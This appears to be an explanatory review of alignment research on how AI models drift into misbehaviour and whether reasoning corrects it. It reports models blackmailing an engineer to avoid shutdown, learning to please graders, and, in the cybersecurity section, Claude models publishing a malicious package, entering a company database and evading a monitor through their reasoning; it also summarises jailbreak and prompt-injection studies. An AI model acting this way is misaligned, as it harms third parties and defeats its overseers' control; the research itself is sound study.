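Anthropic's researchers also gave a misaligned model further safety training, after which it behaved well in some contexts and badly in others. One explanation is that the safety training included few examples from some contexts. If so, testers should look in situations unlike the safety training, even if the model never misbehaved there before. Another explanation is that the bad behaviour survived in tasks where earlier training had rewarded it. Testers should then look at those tasks, which may be among the ones the model practised most.

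In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how such contexts arise. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

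They got larger effects by mixing insecure computer code with harmless conversations. A model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when its instructions asked for each answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code. Some misalignment also remained under such cues when the researchers trained a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

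These triggers all resemble the bad training data, which seems to favour the second explanation. But the good training had also missed these contexts, since the harmless recipes contained no fish and the harmless conversations were unlike the coding data. Presumably the models learned the behaviour from the bad data and kept it in these contexts because the good data didn't cover them.

Thin coverage in training may also be enough by itself to cause bad behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. Adding descriptions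 of tools to some of those conversations made the model improve faster on tests where it could act, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

The researchers think that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, even though those stories weren't about blackmail.

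Their case against the other explanation is weaker. They point out that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which they would not expect if that training rewarded misbehaviour. But the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether training on other tasks had rewarded ruthless behaviour.

A cleaner test would use two kinds of task absent from safety training and reward cheating in only one of them. Misbehaviour in both would suggest that safety training covered too few kinds of task, while misbehaviour only where cheating was rewarded would suggest that the reward caused it. The researchers could then add safety training on the task that had rewarded cheating and see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

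### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, every task has a grader, the person or program that decides the reward. A model might learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency at several points in the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

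They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented articles and textbooks that described opposite preferences. One copy learned that graders like a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, dislikes it. The other copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

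If one copy uses the style 70% of the time when the grader likes it, and the other uses it 30% of the time when the grader dislikes it, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the authority other than the grader has a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using that tool.

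This is fairly direct evidence of drift, because it comes from comparing checkpoints of one training run, with no attacker involved. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so a finished model might behave differently. The grader scored every task, so the drift occurred where training gave the most feedback. That counts against the prediction that misaligned values appear first where a system gets the least scrutiny.

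But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model might want approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid changes to its other goals, and the measure cannot distinguish between these motives.

### Whether a model values a means for what it leads to

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure in *Utility Engineering* (2025) whether language models value some things as means to other ends. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two possible states of the world and converted the choices into a utility for each state, a number that represents how much the model prefers it.

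For the test of means, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible outcomes. One starting state might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the outcomes have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, and a starting state *s* leads to the first with probability *p*(*s*), the state's value as a means is

$$V(s)=p(s)\,r_1+\big(1-p(s)\big)\,r_2$$

The researchers looked for the rewards that made these values match the model's utilities most closely. The match was closer for larger models. It was poor when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models' preferences reflect how likely one thing really is to lead to another.

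A good fit still cannot show that a model values a state only for what it leads to. Suppose the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, so the two starting states are worth 7 and 2. A model that works out what each state leads to will give them those utilities, but so will a model that stored the numbers 7 and 2 in training and now wants the first state for its own sake. The poor fit with unrealistic probabilities does not distinguish the two models either, because the stored numbers also reflect realistic probabilities.

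Researchers could tell them apart by convincing the model that the probabilities were swapped. The first model should reverse its preference, while the second should keep it. This would be a form of outcome devaluation, a test that psychologists use on rats.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how strongly models prefer outcomes that would give an AI more power. The preference for non-coercive power was moderate and was no stronger in more capable models. More capable models generally had a preference against coercive power. These results do not support the idea that a preference for power grows steadily with capability, but they too leave open whether models prefer power as a means or as an end.

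### How written reasoning differs from game search

KataGo's search follows a fixed formula, and the rules of Go determine the score of any line of play that reaches the end of the game. When a language model reasons in writing, the same network generates the options, predicts their results, evaluates them and determines when to stop. If training has distorted the network's judgment, the distortion can affect all of these steps.

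A language model has no equivalent of KataGo's growing bonus for neglected moves, so nothing forces it to reconsider an option it dismissed early in its reasoning. It also generates each new sentence from the text so far, including its own earlier sentences, so an early conclusion can influence later ones.

On some tasks, a model can get an outside check by running a program or having a computer verify a proof, and the result may contradict what it wrote. No such check can settle whether an action was fair or how much influence is worth having. Developers can reward the answers they like, but then the model may learn to please the grader.

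Written reasoning also has an advantage over game search, which cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. A language model can write down a rule it has learned, check whether its plan breaks that rule, and even evaluate whether its goal makes sense. Whether it does any of this, and whether it acts on the result, depends on its training.

### More reasoning against attacks

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well extra reasoning protects two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks. Some attacks filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. When the task had a clear right answer, more reasoning usually brought the attackers' success rate close to zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist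 these attacks.

They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its safety rules. The testers needed 11 attempts on average to succeed at the lowest of five levels of reasoning, compared with about 23 at the highest. When the testers reused prompts that had worked at one level, the prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Most of that drop came by the third level, where the rate was 21%.

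More reasoning did not stop every attack:

- An attacking program could rewrite a harmful request so that its purpose was no longer obvious. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this to unclear rules, because many of the answers may not have broken OpenAI's policies.
- An attacker with access to the model's internals could insert specially optimized numbers in place of words. Without limits on those numbers, the attack soon worked almost every time. With limits, more reasoning helped, but an attacker who inserted enough of them still often succeeded.
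- Some prompts made the model reason less, which left it more vulnerable. This worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a law more carefully with more time but cannot make up for a badly written law. Their results therefore suggest that deliberation can correct how a model applies a standard it already has, but provide much less evidence about whether deliberation can correct the standard itself.

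*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained more from reasoning than less robust ones. If the same holds for values, reasoning would help least in the contexts that safety training missed.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust too. But if an attacker can access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust, because it gives the attacker more places to interfere.

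### Quick and deliberated answers

Comparing a model's immediate answers with those it gives after reasoning is a more direct test of whether deliberation improves its values. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

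The content of the reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. The researchers removed the final decision from samples of one model's reasoning and asked a second model to predict it. The second model was about 97% accurate when the first had chosen honesty, but only 53% accurate when the first had chosen deception, which is close to chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, whichever option it ended up recommending.

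Deceptive answers were also much less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question or having the model reason again often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one, but rarely the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal states, so a model that keeps writing will tend to end up there.

If that is right, longer reasoning leads a model toward whichever answer its training made most stable. This helps when training has made honesty the default. But if drift had made a bad value equally stable, reasoning might lead the model toward that value instead. The experiment did not test this, because its models were mostly honest from the start.

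In 2025, OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research tried training models to reason about rules against covert action. Højmark and colleagues point out a related problem with this kind of training, which is that a model that mainly seeks reward may behave honestly only because it infers that someone is grading its honesty. Good behaviour in a test would then not show how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking.

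In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found a less favourable effect of reasoning. They asked models which of ten basic values, such as security and achievement, they would encourage when advising someone in a particular dilemma. The models then wrote their advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice encouraged. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

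| Model | Immediate advice | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning weakened the match in three of the four models. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that were then missing from its advice. Correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning behind it.

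The changes are small, and a weaker match is not necessarily a mistake, because a model might state its values carelessly and then give better advice once it has thought about the person's problem. The two studies also used different tasks. The honesty dilemmas offer two options, one of which models already tend to favour, whereas models giving advice had to balance ten values that often conflict.

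### When reasoning explains the evidence away

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, although nobody was trying to mislead them. The models were meant to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines how the models reasoned about the evidence they had.

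In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a company's database. Throughout, its reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation.

Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. The researchers showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. In its reasoning, it attributed the results to a simulation in 72% of steps and did not address whether the systems were real in the rest.

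Mythos 5 also grew more certain that its actions were not affecting real systems. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether they might be. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action and later to close to zero, although the evidence for real effects had become stronger. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of those cases.

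Another experiment helps to tell a mistaken belief from a distorted standard. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour.

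The model's behavior also still depended on whether its targets were real. When a line of output stated that it was dealing with the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The risk of harm seems to have outweighed finishing the task only when the model was nearly certain that the targets were real.

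The model's own recent actions also affected what it did. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next step, but only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

A second model, which Anthropic had not released, deliberated much more and still reached the wrong conclusion. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a complete replica. When the researchers replayed this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement said it was a simulation.

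These failures resemble KataGo's in that an early judgment shaped how the system assessed everything that followed. But KataGo usually corrects itself when its search reaches the capture of the ring, whereas these models saw real-world results and explained them away. Their reasoning could also mislead other systems. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

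Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. It suggests that the models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. That assumption would usually have been correct in training, so training would have done little to correct it. However, Mythos 5 used the assumption to justify reckless or dishonest actions in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on.

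Reinforcement learning did not increase biased reasoning in the newer models that Anthropic tested at several stages. On a scale from 1 to 10 (higher means more biased), Claude Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in this training to 1.7 near the end. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below 2 throughout. Anthropic was not measuring the models' judgment during training, so drift can improve judgment even when nobody is monitoring it.

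The content of the training tasks seems to matter a lot. Anthropic had developed tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. In these tasks, as in mazes with surplus keys, persistence doesn't bring the success it usually does. Anthropic left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with a wider range of such tasks. That version's average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model's fell only to 4.1.
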